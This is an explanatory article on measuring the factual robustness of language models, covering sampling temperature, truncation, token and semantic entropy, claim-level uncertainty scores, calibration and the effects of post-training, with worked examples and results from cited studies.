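# Measuring the factual robustness of language models from their own generation behaviour

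## What does it mean for a model's factual answer to be robust?

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and a rule picks one. Its answer to a factual question therefore depends on the question's wording and this rule, as well as on what the model has stored. Factual robustness is the extent to which a correct answer stays correct when the wording or the rule changes.

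The correct answer to "Who introduced the first quantized model of the atom?" is Niels Bohr. A model might give Bohr a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over other names. It answers Bohr every time if it always picks the most probable name, but if it samples from these probabilities, it gives a wrong name about once in ten tries, and a set of ten tries has about a 65% chance of including at least one wrong name. A test that asks the question once and takes the most probable name marks the model correct, but doesn't show how often it would be wrong when sampling. The question is one of the examples in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025); the probabilities are illustrative.

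Real models behave this way. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that was asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" (Sotorasib is a cancer drug). Given identical instructions, the model sometimes correctly named the G12C form of the protein KRAS and sometimes incorrectly named the G12D form.

### How scores become an answer

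The unit that a model produces at each step is a token, which is a word or part of a word. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

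$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the conversion. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own distribution as it is. Higher values shrink the gaps between logits and flatten the distribution, while lower values sharpen it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, work through a case with only four candidates, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

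| Candidate | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Second | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Third | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Fourth | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

When the temperature rises from 0.5 to 2, the leading candidate loses almost half of its probability but remains the most probable, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number cannot change their order.

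Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It is also called temperature 0, although putting 0 into the temperature formula would mean dividing by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that most software instead treats a setting of 0 as an instruction to decode greedily. Fastowski and colleagues use 0.0001, which gives the same result unless the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

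Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, and fixing the generator's starting value, called the random seed, makes the draw repeatable as long as nothing else in the computation changes. Under either rule, the software appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. A wrong token early in an answer therefore becomes part of the context for everything after it.

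Most people who use a model get sampled answers. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, reports that default temperatures cluster between 0.6 and 1.0. The default is 0.6 in the settings file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in the inference program llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. Some recommended temperatures are well outside this range, such as Mistral's 0.15 for its instruction-following models.

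### The toy distribution

Suppose that "Bohr" is a single token in the atom question and has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1, while nine rival names share the other 0.1 equally, at about 0.011 each. Bohr is then 81 times as probable as any one rival, so its logit is about 4.4 higher.

Truncation, like temperature, affects how often a rival comes out. Many systems truncate the distribution by discarding the least probable tokens before drawing and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-k truncation keeps the *k* most probable tokens. With *k* = 2, only Bohr and one rival remain, and Bohr's probability rises to 0.988. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities total at least *p*. With *p* = 0.95, Bohr and five rivals remain, and Bohr's probability rises to 0.942. With *p* = 0.9, only Bohr remains, so sampling gives the same answer as greedy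 decoding.

The order in which the software applies temperature and top-p also matters. If it applies top-p at 0.9 first, no temperature can produce a wrong answer in the toy case, because only one candidate is left. If it applies a temperature of 1.5 first, Bohr's probability falls to 0.675 before truncation, seven other candidates remain afterwards, and the answer is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The toy case exaggerates what happens at ordinary settings. When La Rosa reversed the order on seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), accuracy moved by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. Still, "temperature 1.5" is an incomplete description of a test without the truncation settings. Temperature, truncation and random seed together make up the decoding conditions.

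A single number can summarise how widely the model spreads its probability over the candidates for one token. This is the token entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The base of the logarithm sets the scale of the entropy. Fastowski and colleagues consider the ten most probable candidates and use base 10, so that the entropy runs from 0, when one candidate has all the probability, to 1, when all ten are equally likely. In the toy case, Bohr contributes 0.9 × 0.046 = 0.041, and the other nine candidates together contribute 0.1 × 1.954 = 0.195. The total is 0.237 when rounded only after adding.

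Now suppose that Bohr still has probability 0.9 but a single rival has the remaining 0.1. Bohr contributes 0.041 as before, the rival contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the entropy is 0.141. At temperature 1, both distributions produce a wrong answer equally often, but the nine-rival distribution has an entropy about two-thirds higher because its wrong answers are spread over nine names. Entropy therefore reflects how probability is divided among the rivals, which the top probability does not show. It does not depend on which answer is correct, so if Rutherford had 0.9 and Bohr were among the nine rivals, the entropy would still be 0.237.

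### Correct, confident, calibrated, robust

An answer is correct if it matches the truth, which in practice means matching a reference answer. A model is confident in an answer if it puts most of its probability on that answer. Researchers also call a model confident when it repeats an answer across samples or reports high confidence when asked, and these measures can disagree. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers, so it applies only to a set of answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

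Only an answer that is correct to begin with can be robust, and whether it counts as robust depends on which conditions are changed and how often it must remain correct. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws eight responses to each question and calls an answer robust only if all eight are correct. Fastowski and colleagues draw ten at each temperature and require at least half to be correct. Sampled at temperature 1, the toy answer would meet the second requirement almost every time, but the first only 43% of the time.

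Any two of these four properties can come apart.

Confident wrong answers are easy to find. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on some questions from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science problems, every sample chose the same wrong option, and this happened for everyone who ran the questions. A test with shuffled options showed that part of this agreement depended on the option's position rather than its content. A few of the questions were probably ambiguous or mislabelled.

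A model can also be confident without being well calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories and asked each for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Of 167 wrong answers, 120 had a stated confidence above 80, and only 15 had one below 50.

Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions, and states 25% confidence each time, is perfectly calibrated but usually wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this guesser as a baseline. Its main measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and the guesser gets 0.1875. Five of the 15 models tested did worse, some despite reasonable accuracy. The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration, so the guesser scores above zero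 despite being perfectly calibrated. Two other measures isolate calibration better. The calibration gap is average confidence minus average accuracy, so a positive value means overconfidence. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the size of the gap across bins, which stops overconfidence in one range from cancelling underconfidence in another, though its value depends on the choice of bins.

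A model can give a correct answer that is not robust. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S model "What is the capital of Toledo District?", a question about Belize, several times, each time after a different set of example questions. The model gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, after some sets, but gave Belmopan, the capital of the whole country, after others. They used greedy decoding, so the difference did not come from random sampling.

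Average accuracy can hide such cases. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions for four current open-weight models, and each model's share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point. This is good evidence that overall recall holds up in this range, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed, because a question that goes from right to wrong cancels one that goes the other way. Few may have changed. *HACK* (2025) checked six answers to each question and found that most questions were answered either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, with a smaller group in between.

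Confidence does not guarantee robustness either. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. It correctly answered Marcelo Viana in all 30 samples, but changed its answer after reading a discussion in which other agents favoured Jacob Palis.

A model can be calibrated without its answers being robust. If it gives 60% probability to one answer for each of a hundred questions, and 60 of those answers are right, it is calibrated, but sampling will still give a different answer to each of those 60 questions about four times in ten. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports a similar gap in conversation, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when it was right than when it was wrong, but gave way very readily when a user flatly contradicted it. The study's score measures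 whether confidence is higher on correct answers, which is a weaker requirement than calibration.

### Two ways to test

One way to test robustness is to change the input and record whether the answer changes. The tester can reword the question, swap the examples that precede it, add a misleading document or dispute the first reply. The other way is to keep the input fixed and examine the generation process through token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples, or the effect of a higher temperature. The Factual Robustness Score of Fastowski and colleagues is a test of the second kind. It combines entropy with the temperature at which a correct answer becomes incorrect.

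Changing the decoding conditions while keeping the input fixed doesn't change the logits for the first token of the answer, only how the system uses them. In the toy case, Bohr remains the leading candidate at every temperature, so greedy decoding always recovers it. Rewording the input produces new logits, which could put Rutherford on top, and then greedy decoding would fail too. A good result on one kind of test therefore does not imply a good result on the other.

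Fastowski and colleagues object that changes to the prompt capture "only the externally triggered side of knowledge robustness". Generation-side tests also avoid the risk that a paraphrase may change the question's meaning, in which case a different answer isn't an error. But input-side tests are closer to ordinary use, because people often word their questions differently and rarely run a model at temperature 2.

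Studies do not always separate changing the prompt from sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. Gekhman and colleagues did both, building ten prompts for each question, each with its own random examples, and taking one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5 from each prompt. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe their method as asking "variations of the same question", but in their experiments they asked the same question seven times, once with greedy decoding and six times with sampling.

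The term self-consistency, the share of repeated answers that agree, has the same ambiguity. Xu and colleagues compute it from answers sampled with one fixed prompt, while *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) computes it across different prompts. A self-consistency score means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

A fixed prompt does not guarantee identical logits, either. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when a company runs the model on its own servers, other requests in the same batch can shift the logits slightly. The wording of a request for the model's confidence can also affect the confidence it states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found stated confidence somewhat less stable when that wording changed (average robustness score 0.913) than when the wording of the question prompt changed (0.986).

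### Why the questions are closed-book

Most of this research uses closed-book question answering, in which the model answers without documents or search. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) introduced the term. Earlier tests usually gave the model an article that contained the answer, or let it retrieve one, so they measured reading and searching as well as memory. In a closed-book test, a correct answer has to come from the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, or from a lucky guess.

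Restricting the test to closed-book answers matters even more now that models routinely use search. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) presents a set of short factual questions that become nearly trivial once a model has tools, and recommends them only for testing stored knowledge. However, closed-book results may not carry over to systems that look things up, because a retrieved page can correct an unreliable answer or change a reliable one.

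Short answers make robustness easier to measure. Fastowski and colleagues cap each answer at five tokens, which leaves few positions where sampling can go wrong and makes it simple to average entropy over the answer. The questions also need answers that don't change. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test whose questions either concern facts that do not change or name a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" If the question asked for the current president, a model could give the answer that was true when its training data ended, and its outdated answer would count as a failure of recall.

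## What do a model's probabilities and repeated answers reveal about a fact?

While a model writes an answer, the software computes a probability for every token it could pick next. Recording these probabilities takes almost no extra compute. Asking the same question ten times takes about ten times as much compute as asking once, and sorting the ten answers by meaning usually requires a second model. Methods that compare repeated answers exist mainly because the token probabilities of a single answer mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about how to phrase it. A model can put nearly all of its probability on one fact and still spread it widely over ways of phrasing that fact.

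### The probability of a single answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$$

Here *x* is the question, *s* is the answer, *L* is its length in tokens, and $s_{<i}$ is the tokens before the *i*-th. If "Niels" has a probability of 0.9, and "Bohr" has a probability of 0.9 after "Niels", the answer "Niels Bohr" has a probability of 0.81.

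Every factor is at most 1, so longer answers tend to get lower scores even when the extra words add nothing to the fact. The usual remedy is to take logarithms and average them over the tokens, which gives the length-normalised log-probability:

$$\frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$$

Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of this average with its sign reversed. Three imaginary answers to the atom question show what the averaging repairs and what it hides (natural logarithms):

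| Answer | Token probabilities | Probability of the string | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-token name | 0.9 each | 0.81 | −0.105 |
| Ten-token sentence | 0.9 each | 0.35 | −0.105 |
| Ten-token sentence | 0.4 for "Bohr", 0.99 for the others | 0.37 | −0.101 |

Averaging correctly gives the first two answers the same score. But it gives the third answer the best score, because nine easily predicted tokens raise the average, even though the name, the only token that matters, has a probability of just 0.4. Farquhar and colleagues use length normalisation themselves, but acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification despite some practical success.

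Neither measure accounts for synonyms. If the model gives "Bohr" a probability of 0.45 and "Niels Bohr" another 0.45, the fact has a probability of 0.9, but each string has only half of that.

### Token entropy

The probability of a string depends only on the tokens in it. Token entropy also takes in the candidates that the model did not choose, and averaging it over the answer gives the mean token entropy:

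$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} H_i$$

This needs only one answer, but also the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position, which some commercial interfaces don't provide or provide only in part.

However, entropy increases whenever probability is spread across candidates, whatever they mean. In the toy distribution, where "Bohr" has a probability of 0.9 and nine other names share the rest, the entropy is 0.237 in base 10. If the model answers in a sentence and is equally likely to begin with "The" or "It", the entropy of the first token is 0.301. The choice of opening word therefore raises the score more than the choice of name does, even though it has no bearing on the fact.

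*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a text that quotes a price. After "$1,", the model gave substantial probability to both "699" and "499", showing uncertainty about the price. After "$1,699 with", its probability was split between "an" and "the".

Averaging can also hide a single uncertain token, as it did in the table. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) found that the highest token entropy in a claim predicted errors noticeably better than the average did. They tested this on biographies, where claims run to several words. The choice between average and maximum matters much less in an answer of one or two tokens.

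### Agreement among repeated answers

The next step up in cost is to keep the prompt fixed, sample *k* answers, and see how they divide. Self-consistency records only the share of the most common answer, while the entropy of the answers uses the whole division:

$$H_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_a \frac{n_a}{k} \log \frac{n_a}{k}$$

where $n_a$ is the number of samples that gave answer *a*. With five samples and natural logarithms, the commonest cases are these:

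| Division of five answers | Self-consistency | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

Both measures need only the model's text, so they work even when its probabilities are unavailable. But they are coarse, and five matching answers are weak evidence that a sixth will match. An answer with a true probability of 0.9 appears five times out of five in 59% of tests, and one with a probability of 0.7 still does so in 17%.

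In *When Models Hesitate*, a student workshop paper from the ACL computational linguistics conference, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this entropy predicts errors. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sampled five answers per prompt from each model at a temperature of 0.7, and graded the majority answer. All five answers agreed in 421 of the 520 prompt-model pairs, and 9.5% of those agreed answers were wrong. In the other 99 pairs, the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time.

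That is a large gap for such a simple test, but the answers agreed perfectly in 40 of the 101 errors, so no measure of disagreement could have caught those.

The paper also reports AUROC, the usual measure in this field. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scoring confidence by the entropy of the answers gave an AUROC of 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.793 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.750 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.643 for GPT-4o. The last figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.514 to 0.768) because GPT-4o made few errors.

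A system can decline to answer whenever the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold. Arana and colleagues found that any threshold from 0 to 0.5 gave the same result, with 81.0% of prompts answered and 90.5% of those answers correct. They take this as a sign that the policy needs little tuning, but the thresholds are equivalent because the entropy is calculated from five samples. No division of five answers has an entropy between 0 and 0.5, so every threshold in that range requires all five to agree.

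The prompts also differed from open factual questions. They were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions about format, such as writing a sentence without digits. AUROC was 0.963 on the format instructions but only 0.656 on multiple choice, the task closest to factual recall. Each answer in these tasks reduces to a number, a letter or a pass or fail, so it is easy to tell whether two answers agree. In free text, "Bohr" and "It was Niels Bohr" are the same answer, but a program that compares strings counts them as different.

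### Semantic entropy

The standard solution is to group the answers by meaning and then compute the entropy over the groups. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed this measure, called semantic entropy, in 2023. Later studies usually compare their methods with the version that Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024.

Their procedure samples ten answers to one prompt at a temperature of 1, with mild truncation. A second model then compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that whenever the first is true the second must be, and the reverse. The comparison takes the question into account, since "Paris" on its own asserts nothing but "Paris" as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" does. Each new answer joins the first group whose opening member it matches, or starts a group of its own. The probability of a group *c* is the sum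 of the probabilities of its strings, and semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

In practice, the sums cover only the sampled answers, and the software rescales the group probabilities to add up to 1. When token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete variant uses the share of samples in each group instead, and it performed about as well.

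A model asked the atom question ten times might answer "Bohr" four times, "Niels Bohr" three times, "It was Niels Bohr" twice and "Rutherford" once. Treating each distinct string as a separate answer gives a self-consistency of 0.4 and an entropy of 1.28 (natural logarithms). Grouping by meaning puts nine answers in one group and one in another, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

Semantic entropy outperformed entropy over strings on real questions. Farquhar and colleagues tested LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five question sets, without any accompanying passages, so the models had to answer from memory. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is true, averaged 0.698.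 This method improved with model size, so its gap with semantic entropy may be smaller for today's much larger models.

Semantic entropy depends on how the answers are grouped, and the grouping can be too fine. One model, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". Because the year does not entail the day, the procedure split the answers into two groups and wrongly flagged the model's answer as unreliable. For a question about the year, a person would have treated them as the same answer. The method also does not help when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

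Longer texts are harder to compare, because two samples of a biography may differ only in which facts they mention first. To avoid this problem, the team broke GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. This method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it required many more calls to the model.

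### Claim Conditioned Probability

Fadeeva and colleagues addressed the same difficulty without sampling extra answers. They distinguish three reasons why a model may spread its probability across several candidates for the next word. First, different kinds of claim could come next, such as a field of study or a year of graduation. Second, the candidates may express the same claim in different words, as with "art" and "painting". Third, they may state different facts, as with "painting" and "sculpture". Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) tries to measure only the third kind of uncertainty, because only that kind bears on whether the text is true.

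The method takes up to ten alternatives to the word that the model wrote and substitutes each one into the claim. A small language model trained to compare statements then labels each new version. If it entails the original, the alternative counts as the same fact in other words. If it contradicts the original, it counts as a rival fact. If it does neither, the method assumes that the alternative would have started a different kind of claim and leaves it out. The score for the word is

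$$CCP(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{entail}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{k \,\in\, \text{entail or contradict}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

where $x_j^k$ is the *k*-th candidate for the word at position *j*, and the word actually written counts among those that entail.

Suppose a model writes "She studied art", with a probability of 0.4 for "art" and 0.2 each for "painting", "medicine" and "abroad". Studying painting entails studying art, so "painting" counts with "art" in both the numerator and the denominator. "Medicine" is a competing answer, so it counts only in the denominator. "Abroad" answers a different question, so it is excluded. The score for "art" is therefore (0.4 + 0.2) / (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.75. Function words such as "the" always count as certain. The score of a whole claim is 1 minus the product of its word scores, so a higher claim score means more uncertainty.

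On English biographies, CCP had a higher AUROC than string probability, perplexity, token entropy and P(True) for all four models tested, though none of the scores was high. For Mistral 7B, CCP scored 0.66 and the best alternative scored 0.60. On 100 claims checked by hand, CCP scored 0.78, compared with 0.69 for token entropy and 0.72 for FactScore, an automatic checker with access to Wikipedia.

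CCP's scores for individual claims could be very wrong. It gave the highest possible uncertainty to the true claim that Heisenberg was appointed director of the Max Planck Institute, but an uncertainty of only 0.141 to the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, which the human checkers had marked false.

In a later comparison of several methods on 16 models and four European languages, Dentan and colleagues found that CCP still had the best overall AUROC. It did less well on the claims it rated most uncertain, where a user would notice errors most. Up to the point where it had found a fifth of the false claims, its average precision was 0.69, meaning that roughly three in ten of the claims it flagged were true.

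Their own method, which reached 0.78, replaces the comparison model with word counts from Wikipedia. It treats two candidates as rivals if they tend to have the same neighbouring words, as "699" and "499" do, because they can then probably stand in for each other. It gives a high score only when the model being tested spreads its probability over rivals.

The two teams report different figures for how much CCP adds to the time needed to generate text. Fadeeva and colleagues measured 3% to 8%, while Dentan and colleagues measured 46% on a graphics processor, using the settings that matched their own method. Their own method added 5.6% on an ordinary processor. The teams used different hardware and texts, but by either measurement CCP adds far less time than generating ten extra answers. Both teams worked with longer text, though. A five-token reply to a closed-book question leaves little room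 for uncertainty about which claim comes next, so CCP has less uncertainty to remove.

### How much log-probability tells about correctness

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) is the most detailed test, for short factual answers, of the methods that need the least compute. Four models answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 real Google searches from Natural Questions. They answered every question at seven temperatures (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0), for a total of 224,000 answers. The confidence score was the length-normalised log-probability of the answer.

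Besides AUROC, Cacioli used a measure from information theory:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct}; \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right when one knows only the model's overall accuracy. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty disappears on learning which of eight bands the log-probability falls into. A value of 0.3 means that it removes 30%. The results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1 were:

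| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 47.8% | 0.847 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 56.0% | 0.792 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 58.4% | 0.833 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruct | 62.7% | 0.760 | 0.151 |

An AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85 is respectable for a signal that requires no computation beyond generating the answer. Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest log-probability raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for the Llama base model and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. The second measure is less encouraging, since even in the best case 70% of the uncertainty remains. For all four models, the signal was weakest on science and technology, where it removed only 8% of the uncertainty for Gemma, compared with 28% on popular culture.

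Mistral's log-probabilities varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones, while the Llama base model's varied more among wrong answers. A log-probability cut-off that works for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

Accuracy fell for all four models as temperature rose, because a higher temperature flattens the distribution and gives wrong tokens a larger share of the probability. But between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the share of uncertainty that log-probability removed varied by only 0.009 for Mistral, 0.016 for the Llama instruct model and 0.027 for Gemma. It varied by 0.103 for the Llama base model, whose log-probabilities became more informative as its accuracy dropped.

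For the other three, then, log-probability separates right answers from wrong ones about equally well at any ordinary temperature setting. This result describes whatever answers the model gave at each temperature, not whether it keeps giving a particular correct answer as the temperature rises, so it cannot replace a test that follows individual answers.

### A scoring error and a withdrawn result

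These figures come from the third version of the paper, from July 2026. The main result in the first two versions was more striking, that the more accurate a model was, the less its confidence revealed about its errors. In the second version, ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how much their confidence revealed about their errors, with a rank correlation of −1.00.

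The error came from the program that marked the answers. It accepted an answer if its text exactly matched or closely resembled a listed name. "Bohr" would pass, but a correct sentence containing "Bohr" could fail because most of its text was not in the reference answer. Some models answer in full sentences much more often than others. When Cacioli compared the program with 1,200 human judgements, it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

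The new program also accepts an answer that contains a listed name as an unbroken run of words. Agreement with the human judges rose from 0.76 to 0.86, and Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points. Mistral's confidence had been the most informative of the four models', but it fell to third. Cacioli withdrew the claim after the rank correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA, which means little with four models, and to exactly 0 on Natural Questions.

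The bias lowered some accuracies and also affected AUROC. Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.855 under the old marking to 0.792 under the new, while the other three models' changed by no more than 0.013. An answer's length probably affected both its log-probability and its mark, so the marking errors correlated with the signal being tested and made it look better than it was. The same could happen in any study that marks free-text answers by matching strings.

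The new program has not fully fixed the marking. In a further human check, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were correct, and this rate still differed between models by a factor of 2.4. The broad range of AUROC is probably reliable, but the exact order of the models is not.

### What post-training does to calibration

Post-training, which turns a base model trained only to predict text into an assistant that follows instructions, changes what a model's probabilities mean. Three of Cacioli's four models had gone through it.

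Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly before post-training. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Seeing the options before choosing was crucial. Otherwise, a model splits the probability of one answer among paraphrases, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", and the researchers would not expect calibration to hold.

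Models looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that people prefer. But a single temperature adjustment largely corrected their calibration on several tests, which suggests that the training had mostly made their probability distributions too sharp.

Later open-weight models show the same, often large, loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but also raised average expected calibration error from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, raised the error further to 0.220.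 Over the two steps, the error rose from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma model, but only from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama model.

They also asked the models how likely an answer was to be correct, placing the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Confidence was on average 0.16 to 0.27 higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer to the user's turn is therefore an easy partial remedy, but it affects only the confidence obtained by asking and doesn't change the probabilities of the original answer.

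Multiple choice avoids the problem of paraphrase. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, an Apple study, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) handled paraphrase in open questions by grouping answers by meaning. They sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and treated the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated over meanings if the largest group is right on, say, 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

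Across more than 650 experiments, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Size made no clear difference. Post-trained models were often overconfident. A comparison of two Mistral 7B models suggests that direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies, is responsible. The model that had only learned to imitate example replies stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version that had then been through direct preference optimisation did not.

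Their explanation starts from the loss that base training minimises, which is the average of −log *P* over the text that actually occurs. If a model gives its leading answer 70% probability, counting all phrasings, on a group of questions where it is right 60% of the time, the part of the loss that depends on this split is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696. Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce that part to 0.673. Long training should therefore remove this kind of overconfidence, since doing so is an easy way to lower the loss. Training that rewards preferred replies has no such term, so it doesn't correct the model's confidence towards the true rate.

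The argument requires that the network can predict, before it writes the first token, how its answers will be distributed over meanings. This is plausible for a question such as the capital of France. When a model works out a mathematics problem step by step, however, the answer may not be settled until the end, and base models lost their calibration on the two mathematics sets when they reasoned first. On school problems they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right even though many samples gave a different one. The paper proves that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such easy gains. It assumes that real training removes these gains, and supports that assumption with partial proofs and the experiments.

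For factual robustness, the sharpening from post-training matters more than the miscalibration. Multiplying every logit by 2 has the same effect as halving the temperature. If post-training only doubled the logits, the model would behave at a temperature of 2 as its base version did at 1. Both its correct and wrong answers would withstand higher temperatures, with no change in what it had stored. Real post-training is less uniform, but differences in temperature tolerance between a base model and an instruction-tuned one, or between two companies' assistants, partly reflect how sharp each distribution is.

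Comparisons within one model are more reliable, because a uniform change in sharpness doesn't alter the order of the candidates for each token and should have little effect on the ranking of answers. Cacioli's results for two Llama models are consistent with this. The instruct version answered 10.6 percentage points more questions correctly than the base version, but the AUROC of its log-probabilities was similar, at 0.833 compared with 0.847 for the base version. A post-trained model's probabilities can therefore still help identify its least reliable answers, but a probability of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right.

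## Why does raising the temperature turn a correct answer into a wrong one?

Raising the temperature never changes which token is most probable, but it moves probability from that token to the others. A correct answer becomes unreliable once the other tokens together are more probable than the correct one. The temperature at which this happens depends on the size of the correct token's lead, the number of competing tokens and the length of the answer. The derivations below use only the softmax formula and do not come from the studies cited. They help to explain why experiments on temperature seem to disagree.

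### One token against equal rivals

Suppose that the correct answer is a single token, and that *K* rival tokens all have logits lower than its own by *D*. At temperature *t*, the probability of the correct token is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + K e^{-D/t}}$$

It falls to one half when $K e^{-D/t}$, the combined weight of the rivals relative to the answer, reaches 1. Solving for *t* gives the temperature beyond which the answer is wrong more often than right:

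$$t = \frac{D}{\ln K}$$

In the toy distribution, Bohr is 81 times as probable as each of nine rivals, so *D* is ln 81 and the answer breaks at a temperature of ln 81 / ln 9 = 2. With a single rival, ln *K* is 0 and the equation has no solution, so Bohr's probability falls towards one half as the temperature rises but never goes below it.

| Temperature | Bohr against nine rivals | Bohr against one rival |
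|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1.5 | 0.675 | 0.812 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.675 |
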